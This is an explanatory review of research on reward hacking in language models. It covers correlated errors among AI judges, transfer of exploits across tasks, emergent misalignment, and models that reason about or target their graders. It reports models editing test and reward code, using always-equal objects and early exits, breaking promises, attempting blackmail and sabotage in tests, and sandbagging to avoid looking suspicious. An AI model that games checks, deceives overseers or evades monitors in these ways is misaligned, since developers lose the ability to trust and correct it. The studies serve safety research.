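Sorting every attempt into two groups is also crude, as the author acknowledges. A coding agent might briefly reason about what the tests check and then repair the bug properly. In the comments, the author said the intended contrast was between taking actions that lead to high reward and thinking about the grading process. One reader answered that this combines two separate questions, whether a model plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change or as a fixed part of the task. A model could plan far ahead to satisfy a fixed scoring rule, or end up tampering with its scores without planning to.

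The post reports simulations, not experiments on language models. It proposes testing its theoretical model by fine-tuning a language model to reason about reward more often, then training it in environments where such reasoning helps. Researchers would train on single environments first, to see whether a larger gap in skill makes reward-seeking spread faster, and then on larger sets, to see whether a smaller initial boost is enough. The argument depends heavily on whether transfer is stronger for reasoning about reward than for particular tricks, which is an empirical question.

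### How far AI judges share their mistakes

Real training resembles the shared-error case to the extent that graders make similar mistakes. Researchers have measured this similarity in AI judges and in language models answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

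Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. A judge that relied on its own answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. In training, a policy can get false positives of this kind through its ordinary mistakes, without searching for a trick.

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure called CAPA. It takes the agreement between two models' answers, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest amount by which agreement could exceed that expectation. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a positive score means they make similar mistakes.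 CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). This link between similarity and score held for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. But they measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and the correlation doesn't show that similarity caused the higher scores.

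If judges made independent mistakes, a vote among several would remove most errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

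Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). Better weighting of the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and independent panels, even when the method could use the correct answers. However, the correct answer in these tests was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

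Judges that compare two responses also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 response pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation estimate is rough because each judge made only about 30 errors, and its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

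Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. Frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for judges from the Gemini family. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07, so a mixed panel was equivalent to more independent votes. Even so, a panel of only the three frontier judges was slightly more accurate than the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%). The cause of the shared errors is unclear. When Hossain and colleagues trained small judges with GRPO, the correlation between them fell slightly, so GRPO training alone doesn't seem to explain the shared errors.

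*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with language-model judges, which can reason before answering. But when a decision model called Jev made its most confident mistakes, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated them, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

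Part of this agreement may come from the rubrics. On six of the seven sets of tasks with graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower scores than the human raters, which could happen if the raters followed conventions that the rubrics did not mention. An equal reduction in every score would give a policy nothing to exploit, because algorithms such as GRPO compare attempts with one another.

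Even errors that judges share are not necessarily exploitable. These studies gave judges fixed sets of answers and counted how often they failed on the same ones. A question that is hard for every judge produces correlated errors, but a policy cannot make its questions harder. It can, however, exploit a shared preference for longer answers by writing longer ones. Measuring the correlation alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Hossain and colleagues also found that when they concentrated errors in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority vote became less reliable.

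Still, the results suggest that AI judges share more errors than their variety implies. A habit that earns a high score from one strong judge has a good chance of earning one from another. Test suites and answer keys fail in other ways, and these studies don't show whether their errors correlate with those of AI judges. A training run that uses all three kinds of grader could reward fixed habits where AI judges do the grading, reasoning about the grader where tests are visible, and memorised answers where a key is wrong.

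If a developer has a varied set of judges vote on every answer, the vote can outweigh errors that only a few of them make. If each environment gets a different judge instead, every judge's errors remain, but they differ between environments. A fixed habit then earns the model less reward, and working out which judge is grading earns it more, provided it can tell the judges apart.

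## Do exploits learned on some tasks carry over to others?

A coding model that earns reward by ending the test run early with a success signal may have learned only that trick. It may also have learned a habit of looking for whatever a grader fails to check. Or training may have changed its self-image, so that it acts more like the kind of AI system that cheats. All three earn the same reward in training, but they predict different behaviour elsewhere:

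| New situation | Learned trick | Habit of looking for tricks | Changed self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another task with the same loophole | exploits it | exploits it | exploits it |
| Another task with a different loophole | works honestly | exploits it | probably exploits it |
| A chance to do harm, with no grader to exploit | behaves normally | behaves normally | does harm more often |

A real model can be a mixture of these. The argument that many separate grader errors teach one general policy holds only if the habit of targeting the grader carries over to new tasks better than the specific tricks do.

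### Early experiments

Denison and colleagues ran the first well-known test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained Anthropic assistants on a series of exploitable environments that began with flattering a user's political views and moved on to more serious cheating. In the last environment, which they kept out of training, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward. Models trained on the whole series edited that code, but only a small share of the time. Flattery and editing code have no action in common, so the models could not have been just repeating a trick they had learned in training. However, the researchers had arranged the environments in gradual steps.

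In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and smaller models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then cheated in new settings and, when given a choice of graders, preferred the less knowledgeable ones. GPT-4.1 also began to give harmful answers that had nothing to do with grading. The models learned from examples of cheating and never had to discover an exploit, so reinforcement learning may have different effects.

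*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured transfer in both directions. Training a model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Such large effects between very different exploits could come from a habit of looking for tricks, but anything that weakened the model's ordinary good conduct would also raise both rates.

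### When a model learns one trick

Other models learned something much narrower, settling on one kind of exploit when two were available. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can edit both the file with an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checks the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen a few examples of cheating before reinforcement learning, ended up cheating in 96.3% of its attempts, always by rewriting the checker. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, cheated in 60.7% of attempts, always by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

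The researchers then gave their models ordinary programming problems, showing up to three tests and hiding the rest. They report that cheating carried over, which they judged mostly by whether a solution copied values from the visible tests. Neither model had learned this copying on the puzzles. However, as the models learned to cheat, they also got worse at solving the puzzles honestly, so some of the copying may have come from lost skill.

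The grid-world study, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, also found narrow tricks. It trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters in small text-based worlds, where the researchers could compare the visible score with a hidden score for the intended behaviour. On a boat-racing track, the two largest models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. They earned about 22 points on the visible score and almost nothing on the hidden one, where full laps would have earned about 50. Before training, these models scored badly on both measures, so training produced the gap. The study leaves transfer to coding agents for later work.

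The same study reports that larger models exploit these worlds without being trained in them. That claim is weaker because the prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal. GPT-5-mini, the study's main example of looping on the boat track, earned only 9 of about 50 visible points, a poor score for an exploit. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. The evidence is better in a world where a shortcut loses visible points only while a supervisor is present. There, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 visible points and 13 hidden ones.

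### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn a general rule about its grader. They invented grader errors and controlled which ones the model practised exploiting. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, such as news stories and paper abstracts, that described 52 fictional biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor.

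Reading the documents hardly changed how often the model displayed the biases. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. They filtered out examples in which any of the other five could have applied. One of those five was a supposed preference for poems that end with lines about the poem itself.

After this training, the model exploited the five held-out biases much more often, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. The researchers also tested biases that appeared in none of the documents. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as a preference for code blocks, and asked it about a different article. In a control version, the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the training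 to exploit biases, the model followed the preference about equally often in both versions. Afterwards, it did so more often when the article attributed the preference to reward models. The gap grew by 11 percentage points, according to the later replication.

The control makes it unlikely that the model was following any suggestion in its prompt. Two other splits of the biases into 47 and five gave similar results. When the researchers left out the documents, the model exploited held-out and new biases much less. A habit of doing whatever reward models score highly would produce this pattern, but a collection of 47 separate tricks would not.

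The experiment strongly favoured that habit, because a single rule explained all 47 rewarded behaviours and the model had already read it. This resembles the case in the previous section in which graders make different errors and the model can find out which one applies. However, lists of real graders' mistakes are rarely published.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of reinforcement learning. They tested five trained and five held-out biases with 100 prompts each. DPO increased exploitation of both groups.

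Exploits did not carry over when Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to copy high-scoring answers. The model exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than before. They suspect their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have been exploited but wasn't, which taught the model not to exploit it. DPO avoids this because it trains on the difference between two answers, and in those examples neither answer would have used the held-out bias.

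The replication also found a weaker effect for biases that the model first encountered in its prompt. The model favoured biases attributed to reward models only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. So the Llama model exploited biases that it had read about without ever being rewarded for them, but it is doubtful that it would act on new information about its grader.

One internal feature of the Llama model was active both when the model exploited several unrelated biases, for example by adding population figures or recommending films, and when it read the documents about those biases. This suggests a shared mechanism. In the original model, however, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text.

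### Modelling the grader before exploiting it

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) claim in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that training on harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, and that this strategy carries over to other tasks. The best evidence on how that might develop comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026).

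Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a test harness that the model could pass without solving the problem, by using objects that compare as equal to anything, exiting early or altering configuration files. The model saw only the problem statement, which didn't mention the tests or their weaknesses.

At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would pass it and, if a wrong solution would pass, why. Two AI judges scored the answers. The three abilities emerged in this order:

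| Ability or behaviour | Training step at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | about 27 |
| Predicting what the tests will accept | about 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests | about 103 |
| Hacking in at least 25% of attempts, twice in a row | about 164 |

The scores also predicted later hacking. Some versions of the model hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts but scored high on all three questions. Twenty steps later, they hacked in 37% of attempts. Versions that already hacked in 15–30% of attempts but scored low reached only 25%.

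Still, "before hacking" here means before hacking became common. In one example from the study, the model submitted an always-equal object at step 40, treating it as a correct solution. By step 140, it submitted the same trick but wrote that it didn't solve the problem and that the tests would accept it anyway. In that example, the model used the trick before it understood that it was exploiting the tests, which fits EleutherAI's finding that most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning. Understanding the tests may have helped the trick spread more than it helped the model find it.

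At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies under different graders, without telling the copies about the change. For three copies, they fixed two of the grader's three weaknesses. Within 60 steps, these copies hacked in 49% to 61% of attempts, and the remaining weakness accounted for 85% to 91% of the hacks. The model's explanations of that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began to exploit it more.

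This flexibility looks more like a general habit of exploiting the grader than a single fixed trick. But all three weaknesses had been open for the first 180 steps, so the model may have been choosing among exploits it had already practised. A stronger test would have closed all three and opened a fourth that the model had never encountered.

When another copy was trained with an accurate grader, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. When the faulty grader returned after 80 steps, hacking became common again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

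Beigi and colleagues also removed the internal activity associated with the three abilities. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. This is evidence that the model used the abilities when it hacked. But the removal also reduced honest solutions that passed the training tests and only some of the full test set, and ordinary failures became more common. They describe the abilities as dual-use, since predicting what the tests will accept also helps a model do the task properly.

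### A changed self-image

In what researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model rewarded for cheating on tests can become more willing to blackmail someone. Neither a trick nor a habit of looking for tricks explains this. A common explanation is that a language model has learned from text what sorts of characters cheat and what else they do, so rewarding it for cheating makes it more like those characters in other ways too.

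In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about several exploits, through synthetic documents or the prompt, and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its production models. The model learned the exploits. It also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage safety research, though the training had not rewarded any of this.

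Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect on a smaller scale with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about the exploits in the prompt. They scored each model on ten measures of misbehaviour. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, an AI trading assistant could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to hack. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, and it stayed low when the model trained on a version of the environment with the weaknesses fixed.

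The controls rule out reinforcement learning on code in general as the cause. When an inoculation prompt described hacking as aligned behaviour, the models still learned to hack, but their misbehaviour scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't learned to hack. The exploits were the same, so what cheating implied about the model itself seems to have mattered. But an earlier open replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the result may depend on the model or the environment.

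Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model a better opinion of cheating before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model accepted this view, defended it in debates and rated its own hacks more favourably. After the same reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that weren't given the documents.

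Some of that increase may have other causes. The documents made the model worse on the blackmail test even before it learned to hack, although the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. The model also learned to hack sooner, so it spent more of its short training run hacking.

Even so, the result counts against the simplest form of the self-image explanation, in which a model's stated view of cheating determines how it behaves afterwards. Another run supports a subtler form. Documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions that the model had no prior reason to connect with it, and models that learned to hack went on to express those positions. The associations a model already has with cheating seem to influence what else it learns from cheating, and they can be hard to overwrite. A generally bad character would therefore be one of several possible results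 of learning to cheat.

A model's description of its behavior can also be wrong. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a small Qwen model trained to hack could still identify the exploits as reward hacks, but when it used them, it described its code as preventing reward hacking.

Beigi and colleagues found that versions of their model that better understood how to exploit the tests also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. The score for understanding explained 77% of the variation in misalignment and began to rise about 45 steps before it. Because both rose during training, the correlation is consistent with either a habit spreading across tasks or a change in how the model sees itself. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) favours a broad change in behaviour as the explanation,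 and reports that training on beneficial traits also improved conduct in other areas.

### Exploits that pass between agents

Exploits can also spread without further training, when one AI agent reads another's work. The *Transmissible Strategy* study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B to hack, then showed their passing submissions to agents without this training. The submissions came from other tasks, so copying one outright would not solve the new problem.

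After seeing ten examples from the Qwen agent, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Most of the open-weight models rarely hacked, possibly because they lacked the skill. GPT-5.5 hacked more often when it received error messages and could try again, doing so in 24.9% of the episodes in which its first submission had failed.

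These agents were imitating a trick they could see, so the result is little evidence of what reinforcement learning had taught them. The hacking agents provide better evidence of transfer. They had trained only as programmers, but when the researchers asked them to write plain-language plans for other programmers, the plans included exploits. Llama 3.3 70B hacked on 40.9% of problems when the Qwen agent planned its work and could revise the plan, and on none with a planner that had not learned to hack.

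Whether a trick keeps spreading after the original agent leaves depends partly on how hard the tasks are. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from the agent before it. Let θ be the chance that it hacks if exactly one of them is a hack, and u its chance of passing without seeing any hacks. While hacks are rare, each generation multiplies their share by about

R = kθ / u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.05, R is 0.31 if agents solve 80% of tasks, so the exploit dies out, but 1.25 if they solve only 20%, so it spreads. Hard tasks help an exploit spread here for much the same reason as in training. On hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated R was above 1 when the shared code included comments that justified the exploit. These comments also became more common and more persuasive as the code passed from agent to agent.

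### Which models already knew the exploits

Many of these experiments gave the model information that it would otherwise have had to find:

| How the model learned of the exploits | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Documents that described them | Marks and colleagues; Sheshadri and colleagues; the hacking agents in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* |
| Hints in the prompt | Jose and Stastny |
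| Examples of cheating | most of the models that hacked in *Countdown-Code* |
| Its own attempts | Beigi and colleagues; the trained models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*; two models in *Countdown-Code* |

The help made a large difference. Of the eight models that *Countdown-Code* trained without examples of cheating, only two learned to cheat. In the multi-agent study, agents that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning passed on almost no hacks. These experiments therefore show how far exploits generalise once a model has learned about them and been rewarded for using them, but not how often a model would find its first exploit without help.

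PRIME is the main exception among the coding studies, and its detailed results come from one Qwen model built for programming. That model may well have read about always-equal objects and test configuration files before the study's training began. A frontier model would probably have read about them too, which makes the documents less artificial than they seem. But a model could not have read about a learned bias in a new reward model or a mistake in a private answer key, so it would have to infer these flaws from its rewards.

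## Do trained models act on what they believe the grader wants?

A model that acts on what it believes the grader wants can produce the same code as one that acts from habit, so researchers need evidence beyond the code.

Reading a model's reasoning can miss cases where it targets the grader. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from the training of o3. The checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39–42%.

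Sometimes the reasoning is explicit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a user asking a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata for a "grader" that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

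Prompts like this are also an unreliable test, because a capable model may suspect that the grader is fake. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. In another, a model decided that the stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Either answer could come from a model trying to please whoever is really scoring it, even though both look loyal.

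### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the model the beliefs by finetuning it on invented documents, much like those in the experiment on reward-model biases. They chose three matters of Python style that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact one-line expression) or an explicit loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or fail immediately.

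For each style, researchers wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which some authority preferred one option. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents covered only what the authority preferred and didn't show AI models adopting the style, because the finetuned model might have copied those examples.

An early version of the method, which planted one preference at a time, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that serves its users could infer that they may like whatever the grader likes.

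The final version sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. If G is the grader, D is the opposing authority and f is the style, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate of f (G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

These invented figures show how to read it:

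| What the model does | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Mostly follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Mostly follows users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |

The model's tendency to use comprehensions affects both columns equally, so it cancels out of the gap. But a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities, weighs them equally, or fails to recall the documents while it codes. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the recipe needs further adjustment.

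Comparisons across styles and tests use differences in log-odds, because a style that a model almost never uses has little room to fall, and differences in percentages understate changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 2% to 10% adds 1.7 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 58% adds only 0.3.

The opposing authority was the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The law was a control, because a model has little reason to consider it while coding.

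### Testing the method on models with known loyalties

The researchers needed models whose loyalties they already knew, so they finetuned three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gap favoured the authority each model was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

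On the three other coding tests, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, because gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way and the user-pleasing finetuning worked least well. This is plausible, as the finetuning did move the model towards users. But it means the method can rank a model's preferences wrongly when one is weak, and changes in the gap are more reliable than its sign.

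A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Their training rewarded passing unit tests and ignored how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the grader gap on comprehensions changed as follows:

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
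| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b had a stronger tendency to hack and reasoned more openly about reward, which is consistent with its larger rise. The planted documents were about OpenAI's grader, which may partly explain the small gap for Kimi K2.5, a model from a different developer.

None of the documents mentioned editing test files. Learning to hack made the models follow the grader on matters like list-building, which learning a fixed trick alone would not do. The models became more sensitive to the grader in general as they learned the trick, which is relevant to whether exploits carry over to other tasks.

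### Siding with the grader as training goes on

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one run of reinforcement learning that built up o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these involved an ethical choice, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counted.

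The gap in the grader's favour over users, leadership and European law grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps among those three stayed flat or changed much less.

That comparison makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had just become more obedient to any authority in the documents. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints recalled the documents better. If the model favoured the grader from the start and had no preference among the others, better recall would widen the grader gap and leave the other gaps near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

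The rise was also uneven. It was clear on short Python problems and a task about broken promises. On realistic programming exercises and coding problems that included a moral dilemma, the gap grew against some authorities but was uncertain or slightly negative against others. The researchers don't know why. The models may have recalled the documents less often on these tasks, which would make the method least informative on the work that matters most.

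All of this comes from one training run, and users never saw these checkpoints. But gpt-oss-120b is a released model, and its 33-point gap before Redwood Research's training suggests that finished models can have the tendency too.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are a harmless test case, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leadership demands that the task be finished at any cost.

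They then gave the model a coding task that required a particular file-editing tool. A supervisor made it promise not to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint used the tool anyway to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

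Both copies of the late checkpoint had learned that someone in authority wanted honesty, but they mostly kept their promise only when the grader was the one who wanted it. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against broken commitments, but reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest report. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

This checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before the finetuning, however, so the planted belief did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, as we would expect if reinforcement learning had already taught it to expect rewards for completion. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after finetuning on either set of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

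A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory records, showed the same pattern. But the situations in the documents resembled those in the tests, so the result shows that the late checkpoint applied its beliefs to familiar dilemmas and is weaker evidence of how it would act in new ones.

The study also doesn't show why a model cares about the grader. Meinke, who supervised it, has said he makes no claim about whether a model thinks of reward as what the grader wants, as what will update its weights, or as a number in memory. A model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it to protect some other goal would produce the same gap.

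### Thinking out loud about graders

Earlier work on the same o3 run, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), looked at the model's reasoning without planting any beliefs. The paper takes the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move, and applies it to models that reason about feedback or oversight from outside their scenario. For example, a model solving a programming problem might speculate about hidden tests that the task never mentions.

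Metagaming is broader than recognising an alignment test, because a model can wonder who might be watching without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. It also differs from reward-seeking, because a model could think at length about its overseers and then do what it considers right. A model could also follow a grader's preference stated in its instructions without thinking about anything outside them.

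In an account published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming increased during the run on both capability tests and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no such environments. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase, because in the test about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

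Its vocabulary drifted as well. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to overseers outside the scenario. It used "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and mentioned it more often than OpenAI. A monitor looking for familiar words would have missed some of this, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot it.

Misconduct did not rise with metagaming. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private answers, it thought about an increasing variety of possible rewards but misbehaved about as often at the end of the run as at the start. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments throughout this part of the run. The researchers also found no sign of the broad change of character that can follow training on exploits. So a model can become preoccupied with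 its graders without first hacking rewards often.

Alignment training then had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Questions where high scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
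| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

OpenAI does not claim that the last row is a success, although it looks like one. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. The researchers were still working on a way to tell the difference.

Metagaming was rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These rates include only reasoning that a monitor flagged and a person then confirmed, so they probably miss some cases.

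*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows that the late checkpoint followed a hint about reward that conflicted with its instructions more often than the released o3 did. The checkpoint still followed the hint when it was written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, and the model had to decode it by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint despite a warning that humans would read its reasoning if it did, and in one such case it decided that the warning was a bluff.

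Readers of that post disagreed about what sort of model would do this. One argued that a schemer would avoid such an obvious display, so the checkpoint must care about its reward in the current episode and little else. The reply was that no training had yet penalised the checkpoint for looking misaligned, so even a model with hidden long-term goals had no reason to hold back. Both sides agree that safety training reduced the behaviour, but they disagree about how much of the reduction comes from the model getting better at recognising traps.

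### Awareness that the model never mentions

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a report published with the model) covers episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of the model's internal activity still detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes using simple classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. Anthropic found that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others. This difference grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. The model's awareness of graders usually seemed to be a passive belief that somebody would score the work, but in some cases the evidence suggested that the model was choosing its actions to satisfy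 the grader.

Anthropic then used a technique called steering to suppress the model's internal activity associated with graders. Some rewarded behaviours became less common and the model earned less reward, so the activity was affecting its behaviour. But these behaviours were mostly habits of style and presentation, and suppressing the activity caused no serious misconduct.

The same activity was weaker in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. Making those environments look more like ordinary use changed some of the behaviours but reduced grader awareness modestly at most, so something else about the setting must matter too. Neither card reports changing the model's beliefs as Højmark and colleagues did, so the cards' evidence concerns awareness more than reward-seeking.

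Individual episodes can show more clearly how a model adjusts its behaviour to a possible checker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Reflexes or pursuit?

In August 2026, a dispute arose over whether the unwanted behaviour seen in finished models comes from this sort of calculation. A sceptic who regularly used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 distinguished "reward-instilled reflexes", which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which changes when the model gets new evidence about what will earn reward.

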